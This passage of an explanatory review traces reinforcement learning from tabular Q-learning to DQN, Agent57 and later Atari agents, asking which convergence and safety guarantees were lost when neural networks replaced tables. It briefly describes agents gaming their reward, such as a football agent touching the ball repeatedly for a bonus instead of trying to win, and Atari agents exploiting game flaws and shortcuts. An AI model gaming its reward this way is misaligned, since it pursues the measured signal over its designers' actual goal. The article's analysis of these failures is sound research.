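# From tabular methods to deep reinforcement learning: what was gained since 2013 and which safety guarantees were lost

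## Tables, dynamic programming and the guarantees they come with

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts in some environment) learns from reward, a number it receives after each action that measures how good the outcome was. The agent gets only this reward, often late, and has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with the right answer. The subject grew out of optimal control in the 1950s, when the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to compute the best sequence of decisions one step at a time. It took its present shape in the late 1980s, when researchers found ways to learn the best decisions from experience alone.

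The classical theory concerns agents that keep a table with one entry for each situation they can meet. For these agents, researchers have proved that learning converges, estimated how much data it takes, and described the result exactly. Since 2013, neural networks have replaced the table. This made it possible to train agents for Atari games, Go and robot table tennis, and to refine language models, but most of the proofs depend on the table and do not apply to neural networks. Anyone judging whether a trained agent is safe needs to know in some detail what the guarantees were and which of them were lost.

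### States, actions and values

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for then landing in state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that a modeller can always meet this restriction by including the past in the state. Doing so increases the number of states.

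A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, which keeps an endless sum finite and gives early rewards more weight than late ones. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. For a controller that acts every tenth of a second, a discount of 0.95 therefore means a horizon of about two seconds. Harm a minute later has practically no weight, so the discount is part of the specification and needs checking.

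The methods in this section rely mainly on two functions. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that.

A task with two states illustrates these ideas. In state A, the action "stay" gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in A, while "go" gives 0 and moves it to B. In B, every step gives a reward of 2, forever. The discount factor is 0.9. Always staying in A is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. B is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so going there from A is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. The best policy is therefore to go, giving up an immediate reward of 1 for larger rewards later.

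Bellman's insight was that the best achievable values, V∗, satisfy an equation that looks only one step ahead:

V∗(s) = max over a of ( R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) )

The sum runs over all possible next states. In words, a state is worth what its best action pays now plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads. The same equation for Q reads:

Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′)

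These are the Bellman optimality equations. In a finite MDP with γ below 1, they have exactly one solution. An agent that has this solution can act optimally without further planning by greedily picking the action with the highest Q∗ in each state.

### Computing the answer when the model is known

Dynamic programming solves the Bellman equation by repetition. Its simplest form, value iteration, starts from any table of values, puts the current numbers into the right-hand side for every state, writes down the results and starts over. One pass through all the states is a sweep. From zero, the two-state task develops like this:

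| Sweep | "Stay" in A | "Go" in A | V(A) | V(B) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 14.58 |
| Limit | 17.2 | 18 | 18 | 20 | 0 |

For the first two sweeps, "stay" looks better in A because the table does not yet reflect how long B continues to give rewards. At the third sweep, the greedy action in A switches to "go" and never switches back. The values are still far off at that point, which shows that a policy can become optimal long before its values are accurate.

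Each sweep multiplies the last column by 0.9, and the reason applies beyond this example. If we apply a sweep to any two tables of values, the rewards are the same in both and cancel when we compare the results. Neither averaging over next states nor taking the best action can increase the largest difference between the tables, and the discount multiplies whatever difference remains by γ. A sweep therefore shrinks the largest difference to at most γ times its previous size, a property called contraction. This means the Bellman equation can have only one solution. If it had two, a sweep would leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible.

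Contraction also lets us bound the error without knowing V∗. The distance to V∗ is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the latest sweep. In the third sweep the largest change was 1.62, in state B, so the bound is 9 × 1.62 = 14.58, which here equals the true error exactly. We can also calculate in advance that 73 sweeps are enough to bring the values within 0.01 of V∗.

Policy iteration also finds an optimal policy. It computes the exact value of the current policy, switches to the greedy action in every state, and repeats until the policy no longer changes. Suppose the agent starts with "always stay". Evaluation gives V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 20. With these values, "stay" in A is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and "go" is worth 18, so the policy in A changes to "go". A second evaluation gives V(A) = 18. Staying for one step before going would be worth only 17.2, so the procedure stops.

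### Learning from experience alone

Dynamic programming requires the transition probabilities. Most agents do not have them and must learn from samples: in this state, this action, this reward, that next state. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table of Q-values and after each step changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

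The term r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, a new estimate of the action's value. The update moves the table entry a fraction α of the way towards the target, where α is the step size.

With α = 0.5 and all table entries starting at zero, the first "stay" in A has a target of 1 and raises Q(A, stay) to 0.5. The first "go" has a target of 0.9 × 0 = 0 and leaves Q(A, go) at 0. The next step, in B, has a target of 2 and raises B's entry to 1. If the experimenter then puts the agent back in A and it goes again, the target is 0.9 × 1 and Q(A, go) rises to 0.45, because the update uses B's estimate, which now reflects the reward received there.

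Bootstrapping means updating one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. Value iteration also does this. The alternative is to wait until a run ends and average the observed returns, which avoids basing estimates on other estimates. But a full return adds up many random rewards, so averaging out the noise takes many runs, and the method cannot learn anything before a run has finished.

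Q-learning is also off-policy, because its target uses the maximum Q-value in the next state, whatever action the agent takes there. The data can come from an agent that explores crudely, an older version of the agent or the logs of a system that never used reinforcement learning, and the Q-values in the table still converge toward those of the optimal policy. Sarsa, the on-policy counterpart, replaces the maximum with the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next, so it learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including exploration.

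The difference matters for safety, as a standard exercise called cliff walking shows. An agent crosses a grid from start to goal, acting at random one time in ten. Each step earns a reward of −1, and falling off the cliff along one edge earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning settles on the shortest route, right along the edge, where a random step occasionally takes the agent over. Sarsa settles on a detour through the upper part of the grid and earns more during training, because its values take the random steps into account. If the random steps gradually fade out, both methods end up on the shortest route. Off-policy values like Q-learning's describe an agent that no longer explores, so they can be a poor guide during exploration.

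### Six properties of the tabular case

Updates to a table are local. Each entry has its own place in memory, so changing one leaves all the others unchanged. When Q(A, go) rose to 0.45, no other entry changed. Errors do spread through bootstrapping, but only backwards along the transitions of the task, and the discount shrinks them on the way. An error in the entry for B can reach A, but not the reverse, since no path leads from B to A.

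Value iteration is also guaranteed to converge to a unique optimum from any starting table if the MDP is finite, rewards are bounded and the discount is below 1. Q-learning converges with probability 1 if, in addition, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but quickly enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

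The convergence of tabular Q-learning is among the most solid results in the field. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) verifies the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, for finite MDPs in which a fixed policy picks the actions. Zhang was partly motivated by errors in published convergence proofs, and cites a peer-reviewed result on off-policy learning that later needed an erratum because a major claim was wrong. Early proofs for the tabular case also gave each state-action pair its own step-size counter, which practitioners rarely use. Zhang's proof does without it.

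Endless exploration is a more demanding condition than it sounds. In the two-state task, a purely greedy agent that happens to try "stay" first will estimate a positive value for "stay" and still have zero for "go", so it will stay forever. Its estimate will rise toward 10, when 18 was available. An agent that explores will eventually reach B, which has no exit, so the guarantee holds only if somebody restarts it in A. The proof also requires the agent to keep repeating every action, including any that does lasting damage, which is tolerable in a simulator but not where the damage is real.

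An engineer cannot use a proof of convergence in the limit to decide when to stop training. In 1998, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh began a line of work that gives finite bounds instead. For a given error tolerance and acceptable probability of failure, these theorems give an amount of experience that suffices, provided the data cover every state-action pair often enough. With well-chosen step sizes, this amount grows polynomially in the number of states, the number of actions and the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). Because the bound grows with the number of states, it becomes less useful as the table gets larger.

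Unlike the other methods, policy iteration guarantees improvement at every step until it reaches an optimum. If the new policy is greedy with respect to the exact values of the old one, it is at least as good from every state. To see why, consider taking the new policy's action once and then reverting to the old policy, which is no worse than following the old policy throughout. The same holds for following the new policy for two steps, then three, and in the limit for following it throughout. As Murphy explains, there are at most |A|^|S| deterministic policies (the number of actions raised to the number of states), and each round strictly improves on the last until the policy is optimal, so the procedure must reach an optimum in a finite number of rounds. These guarantees require exact evaluation. Q-learning does not guarantee improvement at every step. For example, after its first pass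 through the two-state task, the table ranked "stay" above "go".

Convergence means that the trained agent follows an optimal policy for the MDP as written, so mathematical results about optimal policies also predict the agent's behavior. In the two-state task, staying is worth 1/(1 − γ) and going is worth 2γ/(1 − γ), so we know without running anything that a trained agent will leave A if γ is above 0.5 and stay if it is below. Ties are the only exception. At γ = 0.5 both policies are optimal, and the theory determines the values but not which policy the agent will follow.

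Last, a person or a program can read an entire tabular policy, because it is a finite list of states with an action for each. Given the transition probabilities, a program can also list every state the agent could reach.

### What the theorems leave open

These guarantees hold whether or not the reward is right. If the reward of 2 in state B comes from a faulty sensor and B is in fact a state to avoid, the theorems still guarantee that the agent will end up there. Strong guarantees of optimisation make a bad reward more dangerous, since the agent will find a flaw that increases its total reward. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Some goals also can't be captured by any reward on single states. For instance, it can be hard to tell from one moment of a Minecraft game whether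 the player has sheared a sheep.

The theory also assumes that the agent sees the state. A robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it, and two doors in different corridors may look alike but require different actions. The formal remedy is to replace the state with a probability distribution over the states the agent might be in, and to plan over those distributions. An optimal policy exists, but Murphy calls computing it "wildly intractable".

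Dynamic programming is also limited by the number of states. The computation it needs grows only polynomially with that number, but the number itself grows exponentially with the number of variables, which Bellman named the curse of dimensionality. A task with ten variables of ten values each has ten billion states, and each additional variable multiplies the count by ten. Current computers can handle dynamic programming with millions of states. Backgammon has about 10^20, so a single sweep at a billion updates per second would take some 3,000 years. The guarantees still hold for tasks of this size, but they are of no practical use because nobody can run the algorithm.

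### What a safety analyst would do with each property

Within those limits, the six properties would make an assessor's job unusually easy.

| Property | Use in a safety assessment |
|---|---|
| Locality | Correct one bad entry and recheck only that state and the states that lead to it |
| Convergence to a unique optimum | Treat separate training runs as interchangeable, so that tests on one finished agent hold for the next, apart from ties |
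| Bounds on experience | Fix the training budget in advance and put a number on the chance that a larger error remains |
| Improvement at every step | Approve an update without looking for states in which the agent now earns less |
| Known end point | Predict behaviour from the reward and the transitions before training, and apply theorems about what optimal policies do |
| Inspection of every state | List each state in which the policy takes a forbidden action, or show that there is none |

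Improvement is the easiest entry to read too much into. It concerns only expected reward, so an update can pass this test and still make the agent worse in any respect that the reward leaves out. The last row depends least on the others. A complete inspection is informative even if training stopped early or the reward was wrong, because it examines what the policy does, however it was trained. But the assessor must be able to recognise a forbidden action.

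### Approximation before 2013

Researchers knew long before 2013 that large tasks would not fit in a table. The cautious approach was linear function approximation, in which a designer picks features of the state, the agent learns a weight for each, and a state's value is the weighted sum of its features. Updates are no longer local, because changing one weight changes the value of every state that has the feature. The weights still converge with probability 1 when the agent evaluates a fixed policy on data from that same policy, in a finite task where every state remains reachable from every other. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved this in 1997, and Zhang's Lean code now covers it too. However, the point they converge to depends on the features and need not give the true values.

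TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at the start of the 1990s, used a neural network. The network took the board as 198 input numbers, had a few dozen internal units, and adjusted its weights by bootstrapping over games against itself. After 300,000 games, and with no expert knowledge, it played about as well as the best earlier programs. Tesauro reported in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that adding hand-crafted features brought it extremely close to the best human players. A later version, with 1.5 million training games and a short look-ahead search, finished six points ahead of a human expert over 20 games.

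No theorem explained why this worked. Sceptics attributed the success more to the game of backgammon and the self-play set-up than to the learning rule, and tested the idea by training a similar network with plain hill-climbing. Their doubt was reasonable, because the same kind of update can diverge with a nonlinear network. *Reinforcement Learning*, a recent textbook (Bista, 2026), still lists "assuming tabular convergence transfers to neural networks" among the field's practical pitfalls.

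## Deep Q-networks: putting a neural network in place of the table

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, became the standard test for reinforcement learning without a table. The score provides the reward, the joystick allows at most 18 actions, and dozens of games run on the same emulator. In the usual set-up, the state is the last four screens, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels with 256 grey levels. That makes 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 pixels and 256^28,224 possible states, a number with about 68,000 digits. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so no table could hold an entry for every state.

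Counting every possible screen image overstates the problem, because nearly all of those images are noise that no game ever shows. A fairer count uses the console's working memory, which has 128 bytes, or 1,024 bits, and so can be in about 10^308 different states. No table can hold an entry for each state, and no program can check what a policy does in every one.

A bigger obstacle than storage is that a table holds no information about a state until the agent has visited it. If the ball is one pixel further left, the screen counts as a new state, and its entry still has its starting value. An agent with a table would spend most of its training in states it had never visited. The agent needs function approximation so that experience on one screen also changes the values of similar screens.

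Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that games researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate, and that many students' theses had confirmed it. The first convincing counterexample came from the company DeepMind, where Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to estimate Q-values directly from the screen. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they called it a deep Q-network, or DQN.

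### From the screen to an action

The console produces 60 colour pictures a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. A fixed program turns each picture grey, shrinks it and crops it to the playing area. It then stacks the last four, because one picture does not show which way a ball is moving. This only partly restores the Markov property, because the agent's input still lacks anything that happened earlier and left no trace on the screen.

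To save computation, the agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame and repeats it in between. In Space Invaders this made the enemy's lasers invisible, because they blink in step with the skipped frames, so Mnih and colleagues used every third frame for that game. The problem is a useful warning for assessors, because an agent can't learn to avoid a hazard that the preprocessing removes.

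The stack of pictures goes into a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image to detect a pattern wherever it appears. The first layer has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, and the second has 32 filters of 4 by 4. A layer of 256 units combines their results, and the output layer gives an estimated Q-value for each action. The network has about 680,000 adjustable weights. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stays at 0.1 for the rest of training.

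### One step of learning

After each action, the agent stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay memory that holds the most recent million steps. It then draws 32 stored steps at random, called a minibatch. For each one it computes the target from Q-learning:

y = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights of the network. If the game ended at that step, the target is just r. The agent then changes the weights to bring its estimate closer to the target:

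θ ← θ + α ( y − Q(s, a; θ) ) ∇Q(s, a; θ)

The gradient ∇Q lists, for each weight, how strongly Q(s, a) responds to a small change in that weight. For a table, this formula is exactly Watkins's rule. The weights are the table entries, and Q(s, a) depends on only one of them, so the gradient is 1 for that entry and 0 for all the others. In a network, nearly every weight affects nearly every output, so updating the value of one state-action pair also changes the values of others.

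When a neural network replaces the table, updating the value of one state can also change the values of states the agent has never visited. Suppose a state's value is the sum of the weights for its features. Screen 1 shows a ball and a wall, screen 2 shows only a ball, and both weights start at zero. The agent visits screen 1, where the target is 1 and the step size is 0.5. Both weights rise to 0.5, so screen 1 now has a value of 1 and screen 2 has a value of 0.5, although the agent has never visited screen 2. This is useful generalisation if the ball was what mattered, but if it was the wall, the update has introduced an error where the agent has no data. DQN also learns the features themselves, so nobody can predict which screens an update will affect.

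| Part of the algorithm | Watkins's Q-learning | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| State | As given | Last four pictures, grey, shrunk and cropped |
| Choice of action | Greedy, with some exploration | The same |
| Reward | As given | Cut to −1, 0 or 1 during training |
| Data for an update | The latest step, used once | 32 random steps from the last million |
| Target | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | The same; since 2015, an older copy of the network supplies Q |
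| Update | One table entry | All the weights, by gradient |

Replay comes from Long-Ji Lin's work in the early 1990s. It lets the agent learn several times from each step and breaks up runs of nearly identical screens. It also dampens a feedback loop between the policy and its training data. If the best action is currently "left", new data come mostly from the left side of the screen. A small change in the weights can switch the best action to "right", and the data then switch too. Mixing in old experience makes these shifts more gradual. Because the old steps come from earlier versions of the policy, replay requires an off-policy method, which is why Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning. DQN therefore combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which researchers already knew in the 1990s could make value estimates diverge.

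The agent also deletes steps from its replay memory once they are more than a million steps old. A table entry for a disaster keeps its value until the agent returns to that state, whereas later updates to a network can overwrite what it learned about the disaster without a new visit.

Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, because scores differ greatly between games and they wanted to use one step size for all of them. As they point out, the agent then can't distinguish large rewards from small ones, so an object worth 500 points gives it the same reward as one worth 10. Even a perfect optimiser would maximise the number of scoring events rather than the score that researchers report.

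In 2015, the DeepMind group published an extended version of DQN in *Nature* that added a target network. In the 2013 version, the same weights determined both the estimate and its target, so each update moved both. The 2015 version computes targets with a second copy of the network, which stays fixed for thousands of updates and then receives the current weights. This slows the feedback between estimates and targets that can make the values diverge.

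### Seven games, then forty-nine

The 2013 experiments covered seven games, with the same network and settings throughout apart from the frame rate in Space Invaders. Agents trained for 10 million frames. The human scores are the median an expert player reached after about two hours on each game. To compare games, researchers usually rescale the scores so that random play is 0% and the human is 100%:

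normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

| Game | Random | Best earlier linear agent | DQN | Human | DQN, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
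| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It was far behind on Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which according to Mnih and colleagues require strategies over longer stretches of time. Averaging can obscure these weak results. The mean of the last column is 143%, but the median is 53%. If we cap each game at 100%, so that a high score on Breakout can't offset a low one on Seaquest, the mean is 54%.

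Training never diverged in any of the seven games, "despite lacking any theoretical convergence guarantees", as Mnih and colleagues put it. But their evidence for steady progress is weaker than it looks. The average score fluctuated during training, because a small change in the weights can send the agent into different parts of the game. The average predicted Q-value on a fixed set of screens rose smoothly, but it is the network's own estimate, which can rise either because play improves or because the estimates are inflated.

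The 2015 version played 49 games and reached human level on 29 of them. The group defined human level as at least 75% of a professional tester's score.

### What an Atari score measures

These results show most clearly that the same learning algorithm, given only pixels and a score, can produce competent players for games as different as table tennis and car racing. The algorithm also learned its own features. DQN did better than the earlier linear agents, even though their designers had subtracted the background and treated each colour as a separate channel, which on the Atari often amounts to labelling the objects.

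Only the algorithm is general. Each game needs a new network trained from scratch, and the network that plays Pong is useless for Breakout. Researchers usually test the agent on the game it trained on, with the same graphics, rules and opponents, which in supervised learning would be close to testing on the training data. This is a bigger problem because the emulator is deterministic, so a fixed sequence of button presses always gives the same result. One evolutionary method from the same period found sequences that exploited design flaws in several games, and its best single episode in Space Invaders scored higher than DQN's.

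Mnih and colleagues guarded against memorised sequences of actions by making the agent act at random one time in twenty during tests. Many later experiments use "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action. Both measures test whether an agent can recover from small disturbances, but neither changes the game itself. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Atari is "far from being solved", because high scores often depend on shortcuts that fail in altered versions of the game.

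### From prioritised replay to Agent57

DQN samples its stored steps uniformly. It trains on one minibatch of 32 for every four new steps, so it replays each step eight times on average, whether the step is a rare success or a repeated failure. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan et al., 2015) illustrates why this is wasteful with a chain of n states in which one wrong action ends the run and only the last state gives a reward. A random agent succeeds with probability 2^−n, so failures far outnumber the one informative experience.

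They replay a step more often if its error, the gap between target and estimate, was large when the agent last used it. With priority p, which is the size of the error plus a small constant, the probability of drawing step i is

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ p_k^α

At α = 0, this is uniform replay. At Schaul and colleagues' setting of 0.6, a step with ten times the error is replayed about four times as often. This biases the agent's value estimates. For example, if an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, its value is 1. The rare reward produces the largest error, so the agent replays it too often and overestimates the action's value. Schaul and colleagues correct for this by giving frequently drawn steps smaller updates, but they apply the full correction only at the end of training. DQN with prioritised replay scored higher than DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games.

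Distributional learning, from 2017, trains the network to predict the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the expected return. An action that always yields 10 and one that yields 0 or 20 with equal chance have the same Q-value, but their distributions differ. In principle, a designer can use this information to choose a cautious policy that avoids very low returns. Most agents still average the distribution and choose the action with the highest mean, so they learn better but don't act more cautiously.

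Rainbow, published in 2018, combined six such improvements in one agent. Four of them were prioritised replay, distributional learning, double Q-learning (which reduces overestimation), and targets that add up several real rewards before bootstrapping. The other two were a network that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, and learned noise in the weights to drive exploration. These improvements helped little in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make dozens of correct moves before scoring.

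By 2020 the best agents had very high average scores but still failed completely on a few games. MuZero, which plans with a learned model, had the highest mean score but was below the human benchmark on six of the 57 games then in use, and on Venture it did no better than random play. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) aimed to fix these failures. Its agent adds a novelty bonus to the game's reward and trains 32 policies in parallel, ranging from ones that maximize only the game score over a long horizon to ones that explore heavily over a short horizon. A simple rule picks the policy for each episode based on which ones have recently earned the highest game scores, excluding the bonus.

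The exploration bonus changes which policy is optimal. In a test room with a single coin that ends the episode, the most exploratory policy does best by avoiding the coin and walking everywhere else. When one network estimated the values of both the score and the bonus, the score-seeking policy also performed worse, so Agent57 uses a separate network for each.

Agent57 was the first agent to pass the human benchmark on all 57 games. It passed 51 within 5 billion frames, but the last one, Skiing, took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play. However, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the human scores may underestimate what people can do, and they report the highest score during training, not the score at the end.

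Skiing was so hard partly because of the discount. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, the game gives its whole reward at the end, as a penalty proportional to the time taken. Discounted back to the start, the penalty for a run of n decisions is proportional to n × γ^n. At a typical discount of 0.99, that is 3.3 units for a run of 500 decisions (33 seconds) but only 0.04 for a run of 1,000, so an exact optimiser would ski as slowly as possible. At 0.9999, the faster run is better. Agent57 could choose discounts up to 0.9999 for each game, and it quickly settled on a high one in Skiing. An older agent with the discount fixed at 0.9999 also beat the human there, but became very unstable across the full set of games.

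### Fewer frames and learned learning rules

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) then reduced the amount of experience needed. Its agent, MEME, builds on Agent57 and cuts 78 billion frames by a factor of 200, to about 390 million. On the game Alien, Agent57 scored about 3,100 points after a billion frames, while MEME scored about 41,000 after 200 million. Agent57 eventually reached 253,000, after 90 billion frames. More training did not always help. On Beam Rider, MEME's score fell from about 68,500 at 200 million frames to 51,900 at a billion, a drop well beyond the reported spread. Exact policy iteration in a table rules out such a drop, because each new policy is at least as good as the last.

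All these agents still use update rules written by people. A system called DiscoRL, published in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), learns the rule instead. A second neural network, the meta-network, determines how agents update their policies and predictions. It starts out random. A large population of agents learns with it, each in its own environment, and the system adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have improved their performance. The rule discovered on the 57 Atari games was then used to train new agents in two families of 3D and procedurally generated environments that had played no part in its discovery. A version discovered on more environments was later used to train agents in the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle Sokoban, among others.

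In earlier work, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) learned a rule on toy tasks alone and found that it achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari. Now Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matches or beats the best hand-designed rules on several benchmarks. It is less clear how best to search for such rules, and Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, note a severe lack of comparisons between methods.

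DQN lost the proof of convergence but kept the Bellman equation, so a safety analyst still knows what its outputs are supposed to mean. DiscoRL loses this too, because its agents make predictions that have no meaning fixed in advance. Researchers have to work out afterwards what the predictions track. So far, they seem to track upcoming large rewards and how random the policy is about to become.

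### The hardest games in 2026

Agents have struggled longest with ten of the 57 games, mostly because rewards are rare or late. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (October 2026) applied an agent called Wayfarer to these games. Wayfarer discovers its own options, which are skills it can select like single actions, such as "go right and down the ladder". One network learns features of the screen that change slowly during play, such as which room the player is in. For each of five features, the agent learns one option that increases it and one that decreases it, and these options tend to take the agent out of areas it already knows. The features must also help to predict the agent's own actions. Without that condition, the slowest feature in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, tracked passing cars that the agent cannot influence.

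In Private Eye, one option led the player to a gun that otherwise takes about 600 correct decisions in a row to reach. The agent had learned this after 6% of the training. At 100 million frames, the options had raised the mean score across the ten games by a factor of 1.21 and the median by a factor of 2.51.

The next table gives mean scores late in a training run of 200 million frames. Dreamer, the model-based agent from *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, learns from several copies of the game at once, while Wayfarer learns from one. DQN and Rainbow were tested without sticky actions, which is somewhat easier.

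| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Rainbow | Dreamer | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 5,882 | 16,930 | 35,640 | 5,077 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 22.4 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 40 | 1,829 | 4,187 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | −338 | 0 | −0.1 | −3.1 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 17.0 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 132 | 160 | 26,287 | 34,418 |
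| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −18,482 | −14,730 | −29,961 | −29,709 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 1,746 | 2,055 | 5,829 | 1,935 |
| Surround | −10.0 | 6.5 | −9.4 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1,619 |

The human is still ahead of all four agents on five of the ten games. Agent57 had passed the human on every one of them six years earlier, but it used up to 390 times as many frames and ran many copies of the game in parallel. Whether Atari counts as beaten therefore depends on how many frames and parallel copies an agent is allowed. In Pitfall!, Wayfarer learned options that cross a deadly puddle and jump over holes, but it never found a way to finish with a positive score. In Skiing, the two newest agents do much worse than random play. This may be partly because Wayfarer uses a discount of 0.99, which makes a slow run look better than a fast one.

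## When value learning diverges, and what has been proved since

DQN's training stayed stable on the seven games tested in 2013, but researchers in the mid-1990s had already found tiny tasks in which the same kind of update makes the value estimates grow without bound.

The proofs for tabular methods rely on a Bellman sweep being a contraction. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, survey what follows from this property. For example, if an algorithm learns from noisy samples with a constant step size, its expected squared error falls geometrically to a floor proportional to the step size.

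With function approximation, the learner computes new values in each sweep and then has to find weights that reproduce them as closely as possible. This fitting step changes many values at once, and it can increase the error by more than the sweep reduced it.

### Two states and one weight

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy found an example with two states. Both states lead to the second, and every reward is zero, so both true values are 0. The learner has a single weight w and estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. Setting w = 0 gives the true values exactly.

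Suppose w starts at 1 and γ is 0.9, so the estimates are 1 and 2. A sweep replaces both with 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the largest error falls from 2 to 1.8, as the contraction property guarantees. But no weight gives both states a value of 1.8, and the least-squares fit is w = 1.08, which makes the estimates 1.08 and 2.16. The largest error is now greater than before the sweep, and each further round multiplies it by 1.08.

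The same thing happens when the agent learns from samples. If the data contain only steps from the first state, the target is 2γw and the estimate is w, so each update changes the weight by α(2γ − 1)w. For any γ above 0.5, this pushes w away from zero. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the weight grows by 8% per update, or about tenfold in 30 updates and 2,200-fold in 100. Each update moves the estimate towards its target but moves the target 1.8 times as far, so the gap between them grows.

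A table given the same data is stable. Its entries start at 1 and 2, and only the first changes, settling at 1.8. That value is still wrong, because the data don't include what happens in the second state, but the error stays bounded. Once the data include the second state, both entries fall to zero.

This failure comes from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the deadly triad. In the example, removing any one of them stops the growth. We have just seen this happen when a table replaces function approximation. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return of 0, and each update would shrink w by 10%. On-policy data also stop the growth, because an agent that follows the task's own transitions spends one step in the first state and all later steps in the second. Each update in the second state multiplies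 w by 0.96, so two are enough to offset one update in the first. If the learner updates both states equally often, w still grows.

Leemon Baird's larger example from 1995 has seven states and eight weights. Those weights can also represent the true values exactly, but off-policy updates still make them diverge. Baird's counterexample has become a standard test for proposed remedies.

A more flexible value function can sometimes prevent divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) added a second adjustable number, u, to the two-state example, making the estimates w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The estimates first grew as if diverging, then fell and converged to zero.

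### Why the maximum inflates values

The maximum in Q-learning's target also inflates values, because the highest estimate is often the one whose error raises it most. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The maximum is +1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.5. With ten such actions, it averages 0.998.

In a table, these errors average out as data accumulate. A network that shares its weights among many states may never eliminate them, and bootstrapping adds them up. If every target overestimates the next state's value by 0.5, the learned values settle 49.5 too high at a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

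Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, reduces this bias by using two sets of estimates. The agent picks the action with one set and takes that action's value from the other. If the two sets' errors are independent, this value is as likely to be too low as too high, and the average in the example is 0. Deep agents usually use the target network as the second set. Because the target network is an older copy of the network that picks the action, the two share many errors, and some overestimation remains.

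Van Hasselt and colleagues compared four ways of computing the target, including one they devised called "inverse double Q-learning". It corrects for overestimation but takes its values from the current network, so the effect of this correction can be studied separately from the effect of using a target network.

| Method | Network that picks the action | Network that supplies the value | Runs with impossible values |
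|---|---|---|---|
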